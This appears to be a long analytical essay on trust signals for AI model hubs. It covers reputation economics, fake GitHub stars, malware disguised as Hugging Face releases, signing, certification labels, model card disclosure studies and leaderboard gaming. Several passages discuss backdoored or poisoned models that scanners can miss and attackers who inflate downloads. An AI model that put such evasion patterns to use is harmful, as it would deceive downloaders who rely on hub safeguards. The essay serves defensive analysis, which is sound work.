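A reputation deters cheating only if the cheat has something to lose. Suppose a publisher could gain G from a harmful upload. Let n be the chance that someone notices the harm, t the chance that they trace it to the publisher's account, and V the amount by which that account is worth more than a brand-new one. Cheating doesn't pay if

ntV > G.

If V is 1,000, G is 300, and people notice 90% of malware and trace 90% of what they notice, the expected loss is 810, so the publisher has good reason to stay honest. For a backdoor that people notice only 5% of the time, the expected loss is at most 50, which is less than G. Merging and compression also lower t because they make flaws harder to trace.

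For an attacker with a new account, V is zero. One seller in Jin and Kato's experiment built up a record at little cost by completing seven sales to earn good ratings, then waited more than three weeks, until eBay no longer showed what the items had been. The seller cheated the buyers in 25 of the next 27 auctions, all within a week, and then abandoned the account. Another seller built a score of 128 before a run of 31 bad ratings. An attacker on a hub could similarly start by uploading a few honest compressed copies.

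Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in 2001 that when people can easily change names, everyone has to treat newcomers with some suspicion, or cheats could start again without penalty. That suspicion also falls on honest newcomers. On a hub, it would hurt a student with a useful first model, while a large company could carry over its reputation from its other business.

### When eBay changed the rules

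eBay later promised refunds to buyers whose goods didn't arrive or didn't match the description. *Reputation and Regulations*, a 2016 study of how this protection interacted with eBay's badge for good sellers, found that sellers with the badge no longer earned as large a premium. Buyers with a guarantee presumably had less need of a seller with a good name. The quality of sellers went up, and bad sellers left at a higher rate. The study puts the overall gain in welfare at 2.9%.

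Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) argue that protecting buyers can also backfire, because dishonest sellers have more reason to join and cheat when buyers feel safe enough to trust anyone. In early data from Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay, they found evidence consistent with this, including less favourable evaluations under stronger protection.

A hub can't offer refunds on free models, but it can make complaining easier. Until May 2008, eBay sellers could punish a buyer who left a bad rating by leaving one in return. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that the quality of the marketplace improved after eBay took this power away. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) concluded that clearer feedback on eBay worked mainly by getting existing sellers to take more care. On Hugging Face, publishers can block criticism on their own models'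 pages even more easily, by switching off discussions. The hub could keep a channel for safety reports that publishers can't close.

eBay also changed what its badge measured. According to AMA's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), an interview with researchers who studied the redesign, eBay thought the old badge was unfair because it depended heavily on reviews, which could reflect things outside the seller's control. The new one relied on actions that eBay could verify. For a hub, these might include testing each compressed copy before release, or fixing a reported flaw within a week. A publisher can do both without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, so such a badge would reward care more than safety. That might be the best available option when nobody can measure safety directly.

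Making a badge harder to get needn't shut out newcomers. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018) found in *Certification, Reputation and Entry* that when eBay tightened its badge requirements, more new sellers entered the markets where it had become harder to qualify. Some established sellers improved their service to keep the badge. The extra entry probably occurred because lacking a badge does less harm when many decent sellers don't have one either.

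### Download counts and likes

Download counts and likes on model hubs are weaker versions of eBay's ratings. On eBay, only people who had completed a sale could rate each other, and about half of buyers did. A download counts whether or not the person ever used the model, and anyone with an account can like a model they haven't tried.

Automated systems and repeated downloads inflate download counts, especially for small models. The counts also miss some use, because a company may download a model once and run it on its own servers for years. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the use of open language models, found that Hugging Face's download counts still closely track other usage data. They are therefore a reasonable guide to which models people use, though they don't show whether those models are safe. Likes can be even harder to interpret. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a survey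 of language models, notes that people may like a model for its speed, documentation or novelty.

Download counts could still help safety indirectly. If a million people have used a model, one of them is more likely to have noticed malware and reported it. But this works only for flaws that users can notice, and only if the downloads come from real users.

### Six million suspected fake stars

On GitHub, people star projects they like, and developers often use the number of stars to choose between projects. Sellers offer fake stars in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched five and a half years of records for accounts that starred one project and then became inactive, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a month of each other.

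A study of GitHub found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably run campaigns to get them. Fake stars made up no more than about 1% of all stars in any month, but they were concentrated on a few projects. In July 2024, one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had run a campaign. A developer who took 50 new stars that month as a sign of quality would often have picked a project whose owner had bought them.

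Hao He and colleagues couldn't prove that any particular star was fake. But 90% of the projects they flagged had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Many had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and the researchers infer that most were malware. Among the flagged projects that survived, AI projects were the largest group apart from spam and malware.

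Fake stars attracted some real ones at first. A 1% rise in fake stars went with a 0.07% rise in real stars the following month, about a fifth of the effect of the same rise in real stars. After two months the effect turned negative. He et al. conclude that buying stars is a poor way to promote a project. That may discourage a start-up, but it won't deter someone spreading malware, because 84% of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days.

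The practice has continued on a large scale. CyberSec24's *Fake Game Cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face Spread Malware* (2026) reports that some of the GitHub accounts in this late-2026 campaign had exchanged roughly 340,000 stars.

Attackers seem to inflate downloads on model hubs too. In May 2026, a malicious repository that imitated an OpenAI release was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face, with over 200,000 downloads in a day. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) called that figure "likely artificially inflated". GitHub's trending page seems to have been harder to manipulate, since only 78 of the 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns are known to have reached it. The count of 78 covers only five programming languages, so the true number is probably higher.

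He and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stars from people who actively use GitHub or have adopted the project, and treating fake stars as a reason to look for malware. Similarly, if a new model's downloads suddenly jump, a hub could scan it for malware before it appears on the trending page.

### Verified names and signed files

The fake OpenAI repository fooled people by copying the real model card almost word for word. Hugging Face can mark an organisation's account as verified, which helps users find the genuine page. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* proposes that hubs also stop unconnected accounts from publishing under the names of major AI organisations. But a rule that reserved only the name "OpenAI" would not have stopped this attacker, who used the name "Open-OSS".

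Cryptographic signing ties a model's files to whoever published them. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key that only the publisher has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recalculate the hashes to see whether the files have changed. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, working with companies including Google and NVIDIA, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models this way.

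Signatures can defeat some attacks. Someone who steals the password to a company's hub account can replace its model, but can't sign the replacement without the company's private key. A signature can also show that a copy on another website is identical to the original. For either to work, users have to check signatures and know whose to expect. "Open-OSS" could have signed its malware, and the signature would have shown only that the files came from Open-OSS.

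Signing is as easy for dishonest publishers as for honest ones, so a signature alone doesn't help users tell safe models from unsafe ones. A careful publisher may also sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned. And when somebody compresses a signed model, the weights change and the original signature no longer matches. The new publisher has to sign the compressed copy, and users then need a reason to trust that publisher too.

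Signatures would help more if they made publishers easier to trace. If every model in a chain of derivatives were signed and recorded which signed model it came from, investigators could work out who had handled it, which would raise t in the formula above. But a signature under a throwaway name adds little, because the attacker can abandon that name along with the account. Requiring legal names would make an identity harder to abandon, but it would also drive away people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

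### The disputed success of restaurant grades

Labels differ from reputation because an outside body tests for a flaw and displays the result, so buyers don't have to discover the flaw themselves. The best-known success is Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades, which began in 1998. Restaurants display an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

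The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported the 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning in a 2003 study, along with a rise in inspection scores. Many researchers, including Klein and colleagues, cite the study as evidence that restaurants improve hygiene in response to grades. The hospital figures were important because scores can rise without any improvement in kitchens. For example, an inspector who would once have given a restaurant 88 might give it 90 now that the two extra points earn an A.

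Daniel Ho and two colleagues reanalysed the hospital data in 2019 and found that the result didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so admissions in Los Angeles were already unusually high and would have fallen anyway. The researchers found the same drop in other southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

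The strongest evidence that grades prevented illness no longer holds, though they could still have an effect too small to see in hospital records. In an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. Customers learn almost nothing from an A if clean and dirty restaurants both get one.

A hub could make the same mistake if it introduced safety grades and average scores rose from 80 to 92 within a year. Models might have become safer, or publishers might have learned how to score well on the test. To tell the difference, the hub would need an independent measure of harm, like the hospital records, and it has none for backdoors.

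### A gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is an American government label for products that use less energy. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that its investigators had tried to get the label dishonestly. They invented four manufacturers and applied for labels for 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star approved 15 and rejected two. The investigators withdrew the other three without getting an answer.

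One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was a room cleaner whose picture showed an electric heater with a feather duster stuck to it. For most products, the scheme relied on manufacturers' own reports of energy use, and nobody seems to have looked closely at the applications. Real companies contacted some of the fake firms to ask about buying their products.

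These results put l, the share of bad products that get the label, at about 0.75 for applicants willing to lie outright. The share of labelled products that wasted energy could still be much smaller, and the agencies in charge replied that 98% of the products in a recent round of tests had met the standard. Both figures can be right, because most manufacturers were real companies with reputations to protect, and their rivals could test their products and report any that failed. A model hub can rely less on these safeguards, because it attracts people who upload malware under throwaway names.

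Energy Star changed its rules the following year. Manufacturers now have to send products to an approved laboratory, and an independent certifier reviews the results before the product gets the label. Certifiers also retest at least a tenth of models each year, and products that fail can lose the label. Anyone with a meter could always measure how much electricity a fridge uses, but the old rules didn't require anyone to check.

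### Security labels for connected devices

Labels for the security of cameras, routers and other connected devices have to deal with hidden flaws that are more like those in AI models. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched a scheme in 2020 with four levels:

| Level | What the device needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections, such as no shared default password and a way to install updates |
| 2 | Level 1, plus secure methods of design and development |
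| 3 | Levels 1 and 2, plus an outside laboratory's analysis of its software |
| 4 | All of the above, plus attempts by an outside laboratory to break in |

For the first two levels, the agency relies mainly on the manufacturer's declaration and supporting documents. The scheme is voluntary for most devices, but Wi-Fi routers need a label before anyone can sell them in Singapore. A label lasts as long as the manufacturer supplies security updates, up to three years. Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise Singapore's labels.

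The levels are useful because they show how hard somebody has looked for flaws. On a hub, a scale could separate models tested only by their publisher from those an outside team has attacked. Even the highest level would not guarantee that a model has no backdoors. It would mean only that named people had searched for a certain time with certain tools and found nothing.

The United States has had more trouble. The Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary label, the US Cyber Trust Mark, in March 2024. The label has a shield logo and a code that shoppers can scan to find out, for example, how long the manufacturer will provide updates. The White House launched it in January 2025, with UL Solutions, the company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, as its lead administrator. The commission then began investigating UL Solutions' ties to China, and the company resigned in December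 2025, before any product had earned the label. A hub that relies on one outside body to run its labels could face the same problem.

### What a model label would need

Labels seem most likely to work when the issuer measures something definite, applies the same test to everyone, checks again after awarding the label, and withdraws it from products that fail. Before 2011, Energy Star did only the first two, and manufacturers could skip its test by lying. Restaurant grading does all four in principle, but lenient inspectors can make the grades mean little.

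A hub could already meet these conditions for some flaws. It could label models whose files contain no code that runs on loading, scan every new version automatically and remove the label as soon as a publisher adds such code. It could also label each model with the share it refuses out of 1,000 harmful requests, though it would have to keep some requests secret so that publishers can't train on them. Retesting every derivative would take computing power but no factory visits. The refusal label would have to state that it covers only direct requests, since a model can refuse all of those and still produce harmful answers for a skilled attacker.

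Backdoors fail the first condition because a hub can't measure whether a model has one. It can measure whether a particular scanner finds one, and could label the model with that result, the scanner's name and the date. If the label just said "no backdoors", downloaders would trust a sabotaged model that the scanner had missed more than they would without the label.

Penalties are also harder to apply on a hub. A fridge manufacturer that loses its label has to sell its remaining stock without it, but a publisher can upload the same model under another name unless the hub recognises it. A hash identifies only exact copies, so to catch altered ones the hub would need to compare the weights, using the kind of tool that traces which model another was derived from. The hub could then apply the penalty to the model when it reappears under a new account, even if it can't identify the uploader.

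## What model cards disclose and whether downloads reward it

Most popular models on hubs already carry something like a label, the model card, but the publisher writes it. Margaret Mitchell and other researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019 as a short, standard account of what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. Some of these researchers later moved to Hugging Face, which adopted the idea. Nutrition labels on food were one inspiration, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). The risk section is optional, and European law doesn't change this for most open models. Chae and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models for companies that build on them, but generally exempts free and open-source models unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

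### Why the counts range from 2% to 75%

Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and the documentation for 376 (75%) contained at least one word from a list of safety terms. The list was broad and included "environment", "availability", "synthetic" and any word beginning with "capabilit". A card that mentioned a model's "coding capabilities" would count as covering both information security and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which may be why these were the two most common topics.

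At the other extreme, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found risk documentation for about 2.2% of 456,545 usable models in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025). They counted models without a card as having no risk documentation, and excluded stock phrases such as "More information needed", which some software inserts automatically.

Other studies fall in between. Liang and colleagues searched 32,111 cards from 2022 for a section on limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to extract standard fields from the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 cards on whether they covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four people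 read the cards of 500 sentiment analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral.

| Study | Models or cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models | At least one safety keyword | 75% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Liang and colleagues | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models | A section on limitations | 39% |
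| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | A section on limitations | 17% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A field on limitations | 17% |
| Erfan and colleagues | The same models | A field on safety risks | 10% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models | Any information on bias, risks and limitations | 4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models | Risk documentation, excluding stock phrases | 2.2% |

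Much of the range comes from which models each study sampled. Popular models have fuller cards, as the two figures from Liang and colleagues show. The results also depend on whether a study counts models that have no card. Fewer than half of the models on the hub had one in 2022, so although 17% of cards had a limitations section, only about 7% of all models had a card with that section.

Even among the sentiment models, which were the 500 most downloaded of 1,207, hardly anyone used the bottom 400. The top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of all the downloads.

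Studies also find less disclosure when they look for substance rather than words. Of the cards that Mamirov and colleagues graded, more than 90% covered the model's design and test scores, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often only superficially. Chae and colleagues criticize cards that say a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test. Liang and colleagues found a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not for production use, in 89% of the limitations sections among the 100 most popular cards they studied.

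Even a detailed card can leave out what an expert needs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes attempts to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. Filtering worked well in some studies but not in one that applied it to OpenAI's gpt-oss. Researchers struggle to work out why the results differ, because cards often omit details such as how much data the developer removed.

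Model cards are also hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they studied, including 97 for information about how to use a model. Someone choosing between ten models might have to read all ten cards in full to find out which ones report a safety test.

The counts are consistent because most famous models have a card that mentions risk somewhere, often in general terms, while there is no such mention for most others. Han and Takahashi's count for derivatives, 147 cards out of 1,298, fits this pattern. With so many publishers silent, the unravelling that would push them to disclose never starts.

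### Whether the claims are true

Kadasi and colleagues ran 500 sentiment models on three public datasets, of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news, and compared the results with the scores on the models' cards. They report that about 88% of model authors overstated their models' performance. About 60% of the models had no score on their cards, so the 88% applies to at most about 200 models.

A publisher could report an honest score and still count as overstating. Hardly any card named the data behind its score, so Kadasi and colleagues couldn't repeat the publishers' own tests. For example, a model trained on film reviews might classify 90% of new film reviews correctly but only 60% of tweets. If its card reported the 90% without mentioning film reviews, the model would be among the 88% counted as overstated.

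They also tried the models on 1,000 comments from Reddit forums about Asian countries. The average score was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 on the cards. Some of that gap probably reflects how hard the comments were to judge, since the four people who labelled them often disagreed. The results show that a card's score is a poor guide to how a model will do on someone else's data, but not how many publishers made false claims.

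For a label, it may matter more that nobody could check a score when the card didn't name the test. A dishonest publisher could report a false score without fear, because no result could prove it wrong. Some cards lacked even more basic information. For 23% of the sentiment models, the annotators couldn't tell which output label meant positive and which meant negative.

None of these studies checked whether safety claims on model cards are true. The closest evidence is from Han and Takahashi, who found that, of the derivatives they compared, the one trained on content safety data had lost the most safety.

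Cards can also mislead by omission. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. Chakraborti and colleagues found a similar pattern in cards. In general, the odds of documenting risks were about 2.5 times as high for publishers who reported test results. But among 789 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by test scores, each standard deviation of higher accuracy was associated with about half the odds of documenting risks, after controlling for factors such as model size and the publisher's team.

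Publishers who had uploaded many models were also less likely to document risks on these cards. This fits the earlier worry that people racing to top a ranking will skip safety work. But Chakraborti and colleagues measured only what publishers wrote, and a publisher could test a model carefully without mentioning the tests.

### Do downloads reward a good card?

If hubs are markets for lemons, the safer of two equally capable models should get no more downloads than the other. Researchers haven't tested this directly, but they have compared downloads with what model cards disclose and with how well models perform.

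Chae and colleagues found almost no link between a model's downloads and the number of governance terms in its documentation. Among the top 500 models, the number of terms explained less than 1% of the variation in downloads. The number of terms depended much more on the developer. Meta and Google used many, while Alibaba's Qwen team used few.

*Learning From the Best* seems to point the other way. It compares the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the least downloaded 80%. The median card was 451 words long for the popular models and 234 for the unpopular ones. The two groups still overlapped a lot, since in a random pair with one model from each, the popular model would have the longer card only about 65% of the time. Kadasi and colleagues found a stronger link among sentiment models, with a correlation of 0.62 between the completeness of a model's card and its download rank.

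These results can all be true, partly because the studies cover different ranges of models. Height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball player scores most, but tall people are much more likely to become professionals. Similarly, a decent card may help separate models that people use from those they ignore, without affecting which of the top 500 gets the most downloads.

The studies also measured different things. The popular cards in *Learning From the Best* had more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub, which help people run a model. Whether the publisher had entered test results in the card's data fields made a negligible difference. The study didn't count risk sections across the whole sample, but 12 of the 18 popular cards its authors read covered intended uses, limitations or risks.

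It did record one safety-related feature, whether a model used the safer safetensors format, and popular models were slightly more likely to use it. This is weak evidence that downloads and safety can go together, but people may choose the format because it works smoothly with Hugging Face's software.

A correlation between good cards and downloads doesn't show that the cards attract users. A famous company has the resources to write long cards and would get plenty of downloads without them, and a publisher whose model becomes popular has more reason to improve its card.

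Liang and colleagues tested whether adding detailed model cards affects downloads. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee added such cards to 42 fairly popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. Over the next three weeks, weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models whose cards the team did not change.

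This is the best evidence that a card can bring in users, although the experiment was small and short. It didn't separate the effect of risk information from that of instructions and examples. Because the models stayed the same, any extra downloads came from the card alone. In the earlier condition for care to be worthwhile, (h − l)B > c, the experiment suggests that B is greater than zero. But if a card attracts as many people to an unsafe model as to a safe one, h − l is zero and the publisher gains nothing from making the model safer.

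### Good models that nobody downloads

Downloaders also overlook quality that would be much easier to check than safety. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 models from four families on questions about maths, coding, science and common sense. In every family, they found rarely downloaded versions that beat all the popular ones. One version of Llama-3.1-8B got 96.0% of the maths questions right, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 80.7% and 40.6%. Picking the top scorer among hundreds of models slightly overstates how good it is, because some of its score is luck, but luck can't explain a gap of 40 points.

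More than 90% of these gems had no documentation of the skill they were good at, so downloaders had no way to know they were valuable.

It makes sense for downloaders to stick with the original model if cards are uninformative and most derivatives are worse. The best official version in each family answered between 56% and 78% of all the questions correctly, while a version picked at random averaged between 43% and 60%. But sticking with the original leaves people who improve on it without a reward, much as the owner of a good used car gets only an average price.

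Kadasi and colleagues also found that downloads correlated only weakly with performance, at no more than 0.27 on any of their datasets. After they gave every model the same extra training, the correlation mostly became slightly negative.

If people overlook a big difference in maths ability, which they could test in an afternoon, they are even less likely to notice a difference in resistance to attack. Kahana and colleagues didn't test the gems for safety. Some could be lemons on safety, since Alssum and colleagues found that fine-tuning on maths made models easier to attack.

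None of these studies measured how safe the models were, so their evidence is consistent with the prediction that downloads don't respond to safety but doesn't test it. A hub could test the prediction by measuring how often 2,000 derivative models refuse harmful requests, showing the results on a randomly chosen half of their pages, and checking whether downloads shift towards the safer models. The comparison would exclude models tagged "uncensored".

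### Lists of forbidden uses

Of the top 500 models, 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists uses the publisher forbids, such as deceiving others or breaking the law. These policies are meant to restrain people who would misuse a model. An honest downloader can't learn from them whether the model has a hidden flaw.

Usage policies may not restrain many people. Chae and colleagues explain that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without asking users to agree to them. A policy can also clash with the model's licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it, and most Qwen models have the Apache licence, which gives everyone broad rights to use them. Qwen models made up 19% of the top 500.

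A policy has a firmer legal basis when it is part of the licence, as it is for Meta's Llama models. But the developer still has to find out about violations, and usually can't see what people do with their copies of an open-weight model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts.

A usage policy is a very weak signal of safety, because a publisher who has never tested a model can copy a list of forbidden uses as easily as one who has spent months testing it.

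### Model cards as labels

Model cards meet none of the conditions that seem to make labels work. Publishers choose their own tests or skip them, nobody has to confirm the results, and a false claim rarely has consequences unless someone catches it. A card can also go out of date when a publisher replaces the weights without updating the text, or when someone copies it to the page of a compressed version.

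Cards are still worth reading for facts that a downloader can confirm, such as the file format or, with the right tool, the parent model. Specific warnings are also fairly believable, since publishers have little reason to invent flaws in their own work. If a medical model's card lists poor results on questions about children, a hospital should probably take that seriously. A general disclaimer is much less informative because it could appear on any model's card.

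### A standard safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card with fixed fields. The publisher would name the parent model and any other AI systems whose output went into the training data, and describe how the model learned to behave safely. The publisher would also report how the model responded to direct harmful requests, reworded ones, role-play and gradual pressure over several messages, along with the number of test prompts, who or what judged the answers, and the date.

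A model card that reports 950 refusals out of 1,000 direct requests from a named test is easier to check than one that warns of possible harmful output. Anyone could repeat the test on the same file, so a publisher who made up the figure would risk exposure. A card with fixed fields also makes a missing safety test easier to notice, because the space for it is blank.

The proposed card also states that its results apply only to one release and that anyone who fine-tunes the model should test it again. Much of the uncertainty about refusals concerns derivatives, so retesting them would help, but they would also require the most work.

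Individuals uploaded nearly 88% of the usable models that Chakraborti and colleagues studied, and larger teams were more likely to document risks. An earlier Hugging Face survey found that the risk section was among the hardest parts of a card to write. The safety card runs to several pages and covers topics from copyright to coded attacks. Documenting the 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives that appear each day would take about 130 hours, even at the 40 minutes an ordinary card took in 2022 and not counting any testing. If the card were required, some careful hobbyists would probably stop uploading, and the card wouldn't prevent careless uploaders from ticking boxes at random.

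The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, whom Chae and colleagues cite, made a more general case against compulsory disclosure in 2011. They argued that it often fails to inform people, while burdening suppliers and crowding out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards, unlike privacy notices, are for technically skilled readers. That is true of a company with its own engineers, but less so of a teacher who wants a homework helper. Chae and colleagues also accept that publishers may report only what makes them look good, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hub to make this harder.

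Software could write parts of a model card. In 2022, few cards had a section on environmental impact, but training tools that automatically wrote part of the card produced about 85% of those sections. Publishers are more likely to disclose information when doing so takes no effort. A language model could similarly draft a card from a publisher's notes, but it could report safety test results only if someone had run the tests.

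Checking whether model cards are complete is cheap. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3 in total. At that price, grading all 3 million models on Hugging Face would cost less than $180,000. But the graders checked only whether information was present, not whether it was true. If a hub ranked models by such a score, publishers could climb the ranking by adding text. Chae and colleagues mention the term "safetywashing" for this problem of looking safe without becoming safer.

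A hub could ask for more disclosure from publishers whose models reach more people. Many of the most popular models come from companies that can afford to produce a full safety card. A hobbyist might only have to name the parent model and explain what changed. The hub could fill in the refusal score itself, so that publishers couldn't invent a good score or leave out a bad one. Most publishers would still have to enter "not tested" for backdoors.

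## What leaderboards measure and how they are gamed

A leaderboard ranks models by score, so someone choosing between ten models doesn't have to read ten model cards. On the best-known leaderboards, someone other than the publisher runs the tests or collects the votes, which makes a false score harder to post than a false claim on a card. But publishers know how the ranking works, and a high rank can bring them a lot of attention.

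### Fixed tests and votes

Some leaderboards give every model the same questions. The best known for open models was Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which from June 2024 used six tests of skills such as mathematics, science and following instructions. None measured safety. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* now lists the leaderboard, which covered more than 11,000 models, as an archived project.

Some leaderboards rank models by votes. On Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023 and is now called Arena, a user types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry method. Each model has a strength θ, and model i beats model j with probability θ<sub>i</sub> / (θ<sub>i</sub> + θ<sub>j</sub>), so a win over a strong opponent counts for more. A model that leads another by 100 points on Arena's scale should win about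 64% of the votes between them.

Fixed tests can measure only one of the four things "safe" can mean, which is how well refusals hold up, and only if the questions include harmful requests. Neither kind of leaderboard searches files for malicious code or checks which model another was built from, and neither is likely to trigger a backdoor. Votes are a poor measure even of refusals, because someone who asks for something harmful may well vote for the model that helps.

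### Where safety scores come from

A few leaderboards do cover safety. *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More* describes four that Hugging Face launched with partners, including one on trust and safety. Users could submit open models to them. The research group AI-Secure takes submissions to its LLM Safety Leaderboard on the hub, but the hub's listing dates it November 2024. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), from the same month, combines five tests, including one for whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. It also cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used on leading models by March 2024.

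Derivatives are the hardest to cover. Han and Takahashi found 2,688 derivatives of just four small models, about a quarter as many models as the Open LLM Leaderboard tested in total. Even that leaderboard covered only about 0.3% of the models now on the hub.

Many safety scores are scattered across papers and company blogs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the safety entries, compared with 15.1% of those for tests of AI agents. So published safety scores tend to come from outsiders, at least for the large, well-known models that dominate the collection.

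Few people check those outsiders' work. Across all subjects, 98.2% of model-test pairs had a score from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

Test settings can greatly change a model's score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on a general knowledge test with one testing program and 48.8 with another. A publisher could likewise test refusals with a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, then leave the instruction out of the report.

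### Testing 27 models before a launch

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that some companies had privately tested several versions of a model on Arena and published only the best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete there.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 27 private models on Chatbot Arena to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten to Google, but none to academic labs. The researchers joined battles on the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. One called "kronus" replied that Meta had trained it.

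Picking the best of several scores exaggerates quality even if the models are identical. Suppose luck either adds 10 points to a score or takes 10 away, with equal odds. A single score is right on average. With two scores, the better one is 10 points too high unless luck lowers both, which happens one time in four. On average, it is therefore 5 points too high. With three scores the average error is 7.5 points, and with ten it is almost 10.

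On Arena, the standard deviation due to luck is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. If the versions' true scores differ, testing them all also helps the company find a better one. The table shows the expected gain from luck and from true differences after 3,000 votes per version. For versions that differ, it assumes that true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from Singh and colleagues.

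| Versions tested | Identical versions: gain from luck | Different versions: real gain | Different versions: gain from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 35.6 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 42.9 | 4.3 |

Singh and colleagues simulated the same thing, but their paper gives two results. A summary reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text and an appendix report about 50 points for 20. The first figure would require true scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, so the second is easier to believe.

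They also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

### Arena's reply

Arena objected that the simulation's result depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points, and that the gain fades as new users vote. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and added that any company could test as many versions as it liked if there was capacity.

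Arena's figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the table for identical versions. Fresh votes remove that kind of error, but not the real gain from choosing a better version, which Arena regards as helping companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a company with weaker models on average can then outrank one that submitted a single model. Both are right, but a downloader has less to worry about than a rival company, because the winning version really is better at attracting votes.

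A model's leaderboard rank is useful to people only if they can get the version that was ranked. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model reached second place on a leaderboard, and users wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

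Open models were also at a disadvantage because Arena had almost stopped including most of them in battles, without announcing it. Singh and colleagues found that this had happened to about 87% of open models by spring 2025. Of all 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. These models' scores rested on old votes against old opponents, and could mislead if users had since started asking different kinds of questions.

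Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. A company that gets a score just before a launch must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena also now lists retired models publicly. But companies can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to, say, three private versions at once.

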